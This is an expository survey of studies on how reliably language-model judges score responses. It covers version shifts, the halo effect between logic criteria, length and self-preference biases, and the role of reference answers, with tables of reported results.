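An agreement figure applies only to the judge it was measured on, and developers replace their models often. Yang and colleagues compared eight judges on four datasets to test whether upgrades bring them closer to the reference verdicts. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. Of 18 upgrades from one model to the next, only this one and the same step on a sample of human preferences made a statistically reliable difference. On another dataset, PandaLM, the 32B model was slightly less accurate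 than the 1.7B model (76.9% against 77.9%).

On PandaLM, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753, against 0.920 for human annotators. On a set of technical questions, it had 0.620, against 0.562 for humans. People agreed with each other only moderately about the right verdicts on those questions, so the judge's higher figure doesn't make it an expert.

In October 2026, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked at what happens to the scores themselves. They describe a judge's score for a response x as

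s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) stands for the judge's assessments on separate criteria, w for the weight of each criterion, b for general leniency, and g for the conversion to the final scale. A new version can change any of these. If only b changes, all the scores shift in the same direction and a simple correction can undo it.

A change in the weights is worse because it can reverse the order of two responses, and no formula applied to the old overall scores can predict which pairs will switch order. Suppose an overall score weights robustness and correctness equally. Response A, with 2 for robustness and 5 for correctness, gets 3.5, and Response B, with 3 and 1, gets 2. If the next version puts 90% of the weight on robustness, A gets 2.3 and B gets 2.8. Separate scores avoid this problem because the user sets the weights, although each skill's score can still drift.

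Zhang and Yang tested three real judge upgrades on a fixed collection of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test cases, but not clearly stricter on the wider collection. Mistral-Small 3.2 failed as a replacement for 3.1 because it gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals.

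Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote a different, specific rationale for each proposal. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, its defect counts distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones better than the old version's did. The model went wrong in turning its assessment into a score, and only for this kind of text, since its scores for code reviews still distinguished good from bad.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial calls on cases of known quality before a new version grades anything important. For logic scores, the trial set would need responses like A and B, which have either good reasoning or a right answer, but not both. If every right answer in the set also had sound reasoning, a judge that had stopped checking the steps could still pass.

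## Whether judges keep the two scores apart

Responses with either sound reasoning or a right answer, but not both, can show whether a judge scores logical robustness and logical correctness separately. A judge could instead base both scores on one general impression of the response. This is the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one aspect pulls the scores for other aspects toward it. FLASK's judge is susceptible to it because it gives all three scores in one reply.

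### A test with four responses

The earlier equation √(x + 6) = x can be used to test whether a judge keeps the two scores apart. A flawless response rejects the candidate −2 because a square root is never negative, and gives the answer 3. A researcher can replace this reason with Response A's false rule, that a negative number can never solve such an equation, or miscopy the 3 as an 8 in the last line. Making neither edit, just one, or both gives four responses.

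Here are the scores an ideal judge might give them, beside those of an invented judge with a halo effect:

| Steps | Answer | Ideal robustness | Ideal correctness | Halo judge, robustness | Halo judge, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| False rule | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Sound | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| False rule | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the ideal judge, each edit changes only the score it targets. The halo judge scores correctness perfectly, but the wrong answer lowers its robustness score by 2 points, while the false rule lowers it by only 1. Its robustness score therefore depends more on the answer than on the steps.

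In an ordinary collection of responses, the two skills overlap, so even an ideal judge's scores for them are correlated. The design also removes this overlap. Half of the wrong answers have sound steps, and the correlation between the two scores is exactly 0 for the ideal judge and 0.89 for the halo judge.

One problem isn't enough for a real test. To summarize results over many items, Chen and colleagues describe a judge by two probabilities:

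S = P(the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it)

R = P(the verdict changes after an edit that should affect it)

The false rule counts toward R for robustness and toward S for correctness, and the miscopied answer does the reverse. Chen and colleagues prove that neither R nor S limits the other. A judge that gives every response a 4 has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its score after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The halo judge in the table also has S = 0 and R = 1 on robustness, so it would get a perfect score in a study that reported only R.

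A response with sound steps and a wrong answer is the hardest to write. In the example, the last line contradicts the line before it, so a strict grader could take a point off for robustness too. One way to avoid the contradiction is to change the question instead of the last line. If the question asks for the solution of √(x + 12) = x, which is 4, a careful solution of √(x + 6) = x has a wrong answer but no contradiction. The grader might object that the response misread the question, but FLASK scores that under comprehension.

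People also need to check the edits. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing what they claimed, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. A filter removed most of these, but three annotators still agreed only 40% of the time on whether the sentences with added detail claimed more than before. The researchers discarded that kind of edit. A model asked to break one step of a proof could similarly leave the step valid or break two.

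Ye and colleagues did not run the four-response test, and none of the six later studies discussed here ran it on logical robustness and logical correctness. Several of them ran parts of it or applied similar tests to other criteria.

### FLASK's scores for eight models

Ye and colleagues report GPT-4's average scores for eight models, on the full set of questions and on the hard subset:

| Model | Robustness, full set | Correctness, full set | Robustness, hard subset | Correctness, hard subset |
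|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.22 | 4.22 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.94 | 3.77 | 3.23 | 2.30 |
| Claude | 3.59 | 3.66 | 2.85 | 2.22 |
| Bard | 3.47 | 3.48 | 2.08 | 1.70 |
| TÜLU-65B | 2.66 | 3.09 | 2.08 | 1.78 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 2.59 | 2.90 | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| WizardLM | 2.41 | 2.70 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| Vicuna | 2.26 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.22 |

On the full set, the models rank in the same order on logical robustness, logical correctness and logical efficiency. Their scores on the first two have a Pearson correlation of 0.99. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would a perfect judge if models that reason well also get more answers right, as one would expect.

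GPT-4 ranked the models differently on insightfulness, placing LLaMA2-70B second and GPT-3.5 fifth. It could therefore tell insightfulness from logic, at least in the averages, but that doesn't mean it could tell logical robustness from logical correctness.

On the hard subset, the top three models are the same on both skills, but the others rank differently. Vicuna, for example, is fifth on robustness and last on correctness. These changes are weak evidence that GPT-4 scored the skills separately, because the robustness differences are tiny. If 13 questions had a robustness score, as the averages suggest, then Vicuna's scores totaled 28 points, TÜLU-65B's and Bard's 27 each, and WizardLM's 26. A change of two or three points on single questions could reverse their order.

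FLASK's training experiment is more suggestive, since LLaMA 7B's correctness score kept rising while its robustness score fell. But the two averages cover different questions. If extra training helped the model with short puzzles and hurt its step-by-step plans, GPT-4 would have produced the same two curves even if it gave each response a single score under both names. Opposite trends on the same questions would have ruled that out. The experiment also covered only one small model.

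The two scores moved together in another experiment, which compared Vicuna with StableVicuna, a version trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Robustness rose from 2.27 to 2.36 and correctness from 2.52 to 2.61, a gain of 0.09 each. Efficiency, the third logical skill, rose slightly, and the other nine skills fell. The changes in GPT-4's scores distinguished the logical skills from the other nine, but not robustness from correctness.

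All these figures are averages over many responses, so they can't show what happens to one score when an edit to a response should affect only the other.

### Edits that move the wrong score

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation), ran that kind of test on short generated texts such as summaries. They designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones unchanged, and GPT-4 applied them to 1,000 texts. GPT-3.5 then scored every text on 11 criteria, before and after each edit. The researchers also asked 40 people which criteria the edits should affect. When the criteria were defined in detail, their answers matched the intended effects 94.4% of the time.

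In one example, the original summary says that Josh wants a tablet and that Brian considers other brands better than Apple. The edited version says that Brian considers Apple the best brand. This contradicts the source, but the sentence is as grammatical as before. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell after four of the edits:

| Edit | Non-contradiction | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence |
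|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted facts | 3.68 | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.22 | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 |
| Wrong connectives | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Contradicting a fact lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points, about three-quarters of the drop in the score it was meant to lower. Spelling mistakes lowered non-contradiction only a third as much as they lowered grammaticality. Their effect on fluency is legitimate, since the definition of fluency includes grammar. If logic scores behave the same way, a final answer that contradicts the reference would lower the robustness score more than a false step would lower the correctness score. The invented halo judge shows this pattern, but Hu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it directly.

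The edit closest to logical robustness inserted wrong connectives, such as "therefore" and "however", between sentences that had no such relation. Human annotators considered this a fault in coherence, but GPT-3.5's coherence score fell by only 0.05. Contradicted facts, by contrast, lowered its scores sharply even on criteria where they were irrelevant.

On a fifth of the texts, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the right scores but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. Prometheus, an open model trained specifically as a judge, did worst at both.

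The wording of the criteria wasn't the main cause. When Hu and colleagues removed the criterion from the prompt, the judge still reacted to grammar mistakes and contradictions, so it probably has default standards that it applies regardless of the prompt. Explicitly telling the judge to use only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The researchers also had judges list the relevant problems before scoring, check their own evaluation against the criterion, or read the definitions of the other criteria. Each method helped somewhat, but none had a significant effect in general. FLASK's instruction to keep the scores "orthogonal" is similar to telling the judge to use only the given criterion, so it may not have achieved much either.

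Detailed definitions helped a little, since scores on different criteria became more alike as the definitions got shorter. FLASK describes every score level to its judge, which should help keep the two scores apart, although the description of the lowest level for correctness also mentions sound reasoning.

These judges are several generations old, and GPT-3.5's failures are weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. Chen and colleagues' more recent test of seven judges suggests that some blind spots persist. The researchers made claims bolder by either widening the range of cases covered or stating the claim with more certainty. On average, the judges were 12.1 percentage points more likely to change their verdicts when a claim was widened than when it was made more certain, and the difference went in the same direction for all seven.

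| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Extending the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
| Using a stronger quantifier | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions of a result | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0% |

Removing a condition can also make a proof invalid. In the problem about a, b and c, only the condition that the numbers are positive rules out the factors 1, 5 and 10. If judges overlook missing conditions in mathematics as often as these judges did, they will give robustness scores that are too high to arguments that omit them. But a missing condition may be easier to notice in a short proof than in a scientific claim.

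### Criteria that rise and fall together

Another approach is to measure how closely a judge's scores on different criteria correlate. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. Four judges compared each response with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Although the prompt told them not to mix the criteria, the Spearman correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

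The researchers also checked whether the overall verdict followed from the five scores. They fitted a linear regression,

oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ fᵢⱼ + εᵢ,

where oᵢ is the overall verdict in comparison i, fᵢⱼ is the score on criterion j, βⱼ is the weight of that criterion, and εᵢ is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. The fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²,

where ôᵢ is the verdict that the regression predicts and ō is the average verdict. A second version added squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The share of variance that remained unexplained was:

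| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

For DeepSeek without reasoning, the five scores explained as little as a tenth of the variation in the overall verdict. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract a verdict from the judge's reply.

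The regression tests whether a judge applies its own rubric when it reaches a verdict, but a good fit doesn't show that the judge separates the criteria. A judge that copied its overall verdict into all five criterion scores would have an R² of 1 despite showing the most extreme halo effect possible. The correlations among the criteria are more relevant evidence, and with values above 0.93, the five scores can hardly be distinct measurements.

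The judges kept conciseness separate from the other criteria, though they largely ignored it in their overall verdicts. Conciseness may be easier to score separately because a judge can see how long a response is without deciding whether it is right. Logical robustness and logical correctness have no such visible sign, though correctness is easy to check when there is a short reference answer.

### How much of the correlation is real

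High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect. A strong model's response is likely to be correct, complete and well written, so an accurate judge should give it high scores on all three.

The two logic skills are also connected by logic itself. In the competition problems described earlier, two open models gave 117 right answers out of 146, and 58 of those had sound reasoning. Suppose that none of the 29 wrong answers did. If a perfect grader answered yes or no on each skill, the counts would be:

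| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 58 | 59 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 29 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns of verdicts would be

(58 × 29 − 59 × 0) / √(117 × 29 × 58 × 88) = 0.40.

A correlation of 0.40 between a judge's two scores on these solutions would therefore be no sign of a halo effect, but 0.90 would be a reason to suspect one. The expected correlation varies between collections of solutions, so no single cut-off works for all of them.

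Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate real quality from the halo effect in essay grading. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its five official competencies. Each judge scored every essay three times. Sunkavalli then fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay and several other factors:

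log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability of score category k, θ is the quality of the essay, α is the severity of the judge, and δ is the difficulty of the competency. The term ρ allows for differences between repeated gradings, and τₖ is the threshold between neighboring categories.

A residual is the actual score minus the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 points for grammar and 120 for argument, and the judge gives 160 for both. Both residuals are then +40. If a judge's residuals on different competencies tend to be high or low together, something other than the essay's general quality is affecting them in the same way.

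The correlation between residuals averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The raw correlations between competencies were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, so most of the apparent halo effect came from real differences between essays. Newer judges weren't reliably better. The residual correlation fell from 0.38 with Llama 3.3 to 0.16 with Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.25 with Amazon's Nova Lite to 0.49 with Nova 2 Lite.

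People show the halo effect too. Sunkavalli first compared the judges with trained human raters who had graded different essays, and the judges seemed to be at or above the human range. A later check had judges and people score the same English essays on the same traits, and the result reversed:

| Essay set | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
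| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human on either set. However, the estimates depend on whose scores the model is fitted to. The same human raters had residual correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to human scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the fit included the judges' scores. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with people unresolved, and notes that the second check might not have happened if the first had favored the judges.

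The judges also had at most 100 tokens for each reply, which left no room for a rationale before the scores. FLASK's judge comments on each skill before giving scores. This could help it score the skills more independently, or its first comment could influence how it judges the other skills.

This method would have another problem with logic scores, because its model gives each essay a single level of quality and doesn't allow for a special connection between two of the criteria. A false step that leads to a wrong answer would rightly lower both logic scores, and some of that connection could remain in the residuals. The four-response test avoids this because the researcher decides which answers have sound steps.

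### When the steps change the verdict on the answer

One of the two edits in the four-response test changes the steps but not the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran a similar comparison in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked ten judges whether answers were right, first showing them only the answer and then adding the reasoning that led to it. The judges had no reference answer. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 23.2% of the 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

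| Judge | Answers accepted, answer only | Answers accepted, with reasoning | Right verdicts, answer only | Right verdicts, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.4% | 79.0% | 54.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

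Reading the reasoning as well as the answers made the weaker judges accept more wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B, the share accepted rose from half to 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate overall, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 29% to 8%. However, the share of right answers it rejected rose from about 9% to 44%. Many of these rejected right answers probably came with reasoning that looked doubtful, like Response A's, although Tu and colleagues didn't grade the reasoning separately.

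A judge's accuracy can rise even as it accepts more wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, 94% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been 94% accurate. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it was also shown the reasoning, but it then accepted 99% of the answers. These included 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

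Better-written reasoning also misled the strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted wrong answers more often after reading the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues then inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made it less coherent, and nearly all the judges became more likely to call the answer wrong. The effect was stronger when the inserted facts were false. The answer stayed the same, so a score for correctness alone should not have changed.

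A judge that doesn't know the answer has good reason to treat careful reasoning as evidence that the answer is correct, so this spillover isn't necessarily a halo effect. FLASK's judge has a reference answer and much less need to infer correctness from the steps. The spillover should be smaller there, at least for questions with a short and reliable reference. When the reference is missing or wrong, a correctness score may largely reflect how convincing the reasoning sounds.

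### One call for each score

If shared context makes the scores alike, asking for each one separately should make them less so. Sunkavalli tested this with six inexpensive judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. Scoring each competency in its own call lowered the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. This is the most encouraging result for any remedy, though the test was small and Sunkavalli hadn't planned it when the study began.

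Feuer and colleagues also compared scoring each criterion alone with scoring all of them at once. The raw scores changed substantially but the ranking of the models did not, so they concluded that scoring everything at once had not caused the problems they found. A stable ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model that is better than another on every criterion will rank higher whether or not the judge separates the criteria.

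*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a larger and more recent comparison of the two methods, though it mainly tests whether cheap classifiers, which return probabilities instead of text, can replace LLM judges. Three fast, low-priced LLM judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric in view. Both methods led to the same main conclusions about accuracy, which errors the judges shared with the classifiers, and whether combining judges with classifiers helped.

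This doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result, because accuracy and the halo effect can vary independently. Suppose a judge scores 100 responses and makes 10 mistakes on robustness and 10 on correctness. Its accuracy is 90% on each skill whether the mistakes fall on the same 10 responses or on 20 different ones. The first case could well be a halo effect, but the second probably isn't.

Separate calls can't remove the halo effect completely, because the judge still reads the same response each time and can form the same impression of it. For logic scores, a researcher can also change what the judge sees. With a reliable reference answer, the correctness call needs only the question, the reference and the final answer, so the steps can't affect the correctness score. The robustness call could omit the reference and the last line of the response, so that a mismatch between them can't lower the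 robustness score. But most solutions reveal their answer before the last line, and a capable judge may work out whether it is right. Without the reference, which made the largest difference to agreement with human raters in FLASK, a judge that can't solve the problem might also miss more of the false steps.

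## Length, style and the judge's own ability

Even when a judge scores each skill in a separate call, it may favor a response for reasons unrelated to logic, such as its length, confident tone or resemblance to the judge's own writing. It may also miss a false step because it couldn't have solved the problem itself.

### Length

A judge has a length bias if it scores a response higher for extra words that add nothing. Length is a tempting cue, since longer responses often do contain more. For 12 models, Ye and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the average length of a model's responses and its average score from GPT-4. These are eight of the twelve skills:

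| Skill | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Insightfulness | 0.763 |
| Completeness | 0.737 |
| Readability | 0.468 |
| Factuality | 0.395 |
| Logical robustness | 0.239 |
| Logical efficiency | 0.148 |
| Logical correctness | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | −0.725 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that scoring by skill reduces length bias, because the correlation between length and score is much lower for correctness than for completeness. But these correlations are across whole models, and models that write more also differ in other ways. InstructGPT, for example, often wrote short responses that didn't fully do what the question asked. Its low scores would raise the correlation even if the judge had no length bias.

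A biased judge can also produce a correlation near zero between length and score. Suppose three models average 100, 200 and 300 words per response and deserve 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5 for robustness. A judge that adds half a point for every extra 100 words gives all three the same score, so length seems to have no effect. If the models deserve 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 instead, a fair judge produces a correlation of 1.

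Twelve models is also a very small sample. The 95% interval for the robustness correlation is about −0.39 to 0.71 by the usual approximation, and that assumes the four sizes of TÜLU are independent models. Ye and colleagues also don't report a correlation for an overall score, so we can't compare the separate skills with it.

Their padding test is better evidence because it changes the length of a response but keeps the content. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite its own responses to the hard subset in more words, had GPT-4 grade both versions, and counted how often the score stayed the same. Scores were least stable with a single overall score, more stable with the general rubric for each skill, and most stable with the question-specific subquestions. This is plausible, since extra words should matter little when the judge only has to check whether a response gives 6mc².

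The comparison favors the finer rubrics, however. Ye and colleagues left completeness and conciseness out of the skill scores because length should affect them, but couldn't take them out of the overall score. When a judge correctly lowers the overall score of a padded response for being long-winded, the test counts the change as instability. Ye and colleagues also describe no control in which GPT-4 graded the same response twice, which would show how many of the score changes were noise.

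The test doesn't show whether padding raised or lowered the scores, but an earlier test by Zheng and colleagues does. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and put the new version before the original, so that every point appeared twice. Claude and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version for 21 of the answers, while GPT-4 did so for only 2. The effect can also depend on the language. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that padding fooled Qwen2.5-7B, a small judge, more often in Hindi than in English.

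### Grading what the judge could not solve

When Ye and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Claude 1.0 as the judge, logic scores rose overall, and weak open models such as Vicuna scored much closer to the proprietary ones, though human raters had seen a wide gap. Ye and colleagues suspect that Claude wasn't good enough at logic to notice the flaws in the weaker responses.

A judge that misses errors inflates weak models' scores most. Suppose 20% of a strong model's responses and 80% of a weak model's contain a false step. If the judge detects 90% of false steps, it flags 18% and 72% of the responses, a gap of 54 percentage points. If it detects 40%, it flags 8% and 32%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points.

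Judges can also misgrade answers to problems they can solve. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to 10 math questions, in both orders, for 20 judgments. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. The count fell to 6 when the prompt asked it to reason first and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. In one failure, the wrong answers in the prompt misled GPT-4 on an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately.

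Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, examined how far a judge's grading depends on its ability to answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked each response right or wrong. They were strict, so one wrong part made the whole response wrong. Five of the models then graded the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human one. This table gives the kappa between three of the judges and the experts:

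| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a human reference, the judges agreed only slightly with the experts on questions the judges had answered wrongly themselves. Those questions may be harder to grade, but that would explain only part of the low agreement, because GPT-4o's agreement with the experts reached 0.81 on them when it had a human reference.

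A model can write the reference answer as long as the answer is correct. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa over all five judges was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own expert-confirmed answers. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references. Unchecked references are therefore risky. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 references that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or a right answer with invalid reasoning.

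Judges sometimes overruled the deliberately wrong references and graded the response correctly. But overruling a reference can also produce a wrong grade when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training, even when they are instructed to grade against it.

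### When checking is easier than solving

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a simple model of grading without a reference. The judge solves the problem itself and accepts a response if the two answers match. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right and k the number of possible answers, and suppose its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. The judge then accepts a right answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c) / (k − 1). The chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half, is

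AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c) / (k − 1)).

On four-option questions, a judge that is right 70% of the time accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.8. A judge that does no better than guessing, at 25%, has an AUC of 0.5 and can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If the 70% judge always made the same mistake as the response whenever it was wrong, it would accept 30% of wrong answers, and its AUC would fall to 0.7.

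In their tests, judges did no better than chance on research mathematics but were useful on factual questions and graduate-level science. The researchers also warn that such results can overstate a judge's ability. Right answers come mostly from easy questions, so a judge could beat chance by scoring how easy each question looked, without reading the answer. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question avoids this problem.

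The model applies to final answers, and therefore to logical correctness. It doesn't apply where a quick local check is enough, such as checking the units or one step of a proof, and many robustness errors can be caught this way. Finding a value for which n² + n + 41 isn't prime takes searching, but confirming that 1,681 is 41 × 41 takes one multiplication. A judge might therefore catch a false step in a solution it couldn't have written. A missing case, such as 1 × 5 × 10, is harder to catch because nothing in the solution shows that it is missing.

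### Do the judges of 2026 still need a reference?

It depends on whether the judge could work out the answer from what it has. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested a question set on which it mostly couldn't. The 755 questions ask for figures such as the median efficiency of a class of solar cells, which a program had calculated from 45,441 records. Judges graded 4,530 answers from six systems, with these kappas against the calculated answers:

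| Judge | With the answer key | With retrieved material | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

Even a very capable judge needs the answer key here, because it can't work out the median of hundreds of measurements from a few retrieved passages. The result is weaker evidence about mathematics, where the question usually contains everything needed to answer it.

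The judges also made different kinds of errors. Given only the question and answer, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of correct answers and accepted 11.1% of wrong ones. Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of wrong answers and ranked the least accurate of the six systems first. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same kind of leniency in tests covering three languages.

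Averages can hide such errors. With the retrieved material, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true figure of 20.4%. It wrongly rejected a third of the right answers but accepted a slightly larger number of wrong ones, so the errors nearly canceled out.

In mathematics, a reference solution seems to matter most for weaker judges. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that when all judges had a reference solution, the best cheap open models agreed with human pass/fail grades of proofs about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that when no judge had one, cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than the best models.

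A reference can do harm when a question has many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing a judge the original article increased its precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. References did help on questions with a single answer.

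A math problem usually has one final answer but often several valid ways to reach it. A reference solution could therefore help a judge score correctness but also lead it to mark down a sound argument that is unfamiliar. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this.

Missing information mattered more than the choice of judge. On one collection of factual claims, three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Feedback from an uninformed judge could also be worse than none. When a model revised its work using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any comments raised the share to 87%.

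The usual way to correct a judge's errors with few human grades is to have the judge grade everything and people grade a small sample, then adjust the judge's scores for the errors found in the sample. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a 2025 conference paper, proves that this method saves at most half the human grades if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. An evaluation that would otherwise need 1,000 human grades still needs at least 500. Good grading matters most for new models, and a new model may well be better than every available judge, in which case this limit applies.

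### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own responses higher than equally good ones from other models. It is hard to measure because a strong judge's responses may be better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's responses had a 10% higher win rate when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. The difference was 25% for Claude, while GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. But the judges also favored some other models, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the higher win rates were due to self-preference.

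To control for quality, Krumdick and colleagues looked only at responses the experts had marked wrong and measured how often judges accepted them. On average, judges accepted their own wrong responses more often than those of other models, whatever reference they had. The gap was especially large when judges had no reference or used their own answer as one, and a human reference narrowed it.

Even without favoritism, a judge could accept more of its own wrong responses than of other models'. Its own wrong responses all come from questions it couldn't answer, while other models' wrong responses include some to questions it could. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of wrong responses to questions it can't answer and 20% of wrong responses to questions it can, no matter who wrote them. It will accept 60% of its own wrong responses. If other models' wrong responses are split evenly between the two kinds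 of question, it will accept 40% of those, a gap of 20 percentage points. Comparing only responses to questions the judge got wrong would remove this effect.

The solar-cell answers may be an example of shared errors. Qwen3-14B wrote all of them, some from memory and some with retrieved material. When it graded them without the key, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers written from memory, compared with 45.7% of wrong answers overall. For Qwen3-8B, from the same family, the rates were 91.3% and 58.0%. The rates for answers from memory may also be higher because these answers sound more definite than answers that rely on incomplete sources.

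A judge from another company should help if the original judge favors its own style, but if the original judge shares an error with the response, a new judge helps only if it doesn't make the same error. A model that has learned Response A's false rule about negative numbers would give that response full marks for robustness, whoever wrote it.

*MSQA* (2026) found no sign of self-preference in a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. People checked 600 of its verdicts on answers to factual questions in many languages, and found it 98.0% accurate on its own responses, 98.5% on GPT-5.4's and 97.5% on Claude Opus 4.6's. If each model supplied 200 responses, the judge made 4, 3 and 5 mistakes respectively, which is too few to rule out a small bias. Short factual answers also leave little room for a faulty argument.

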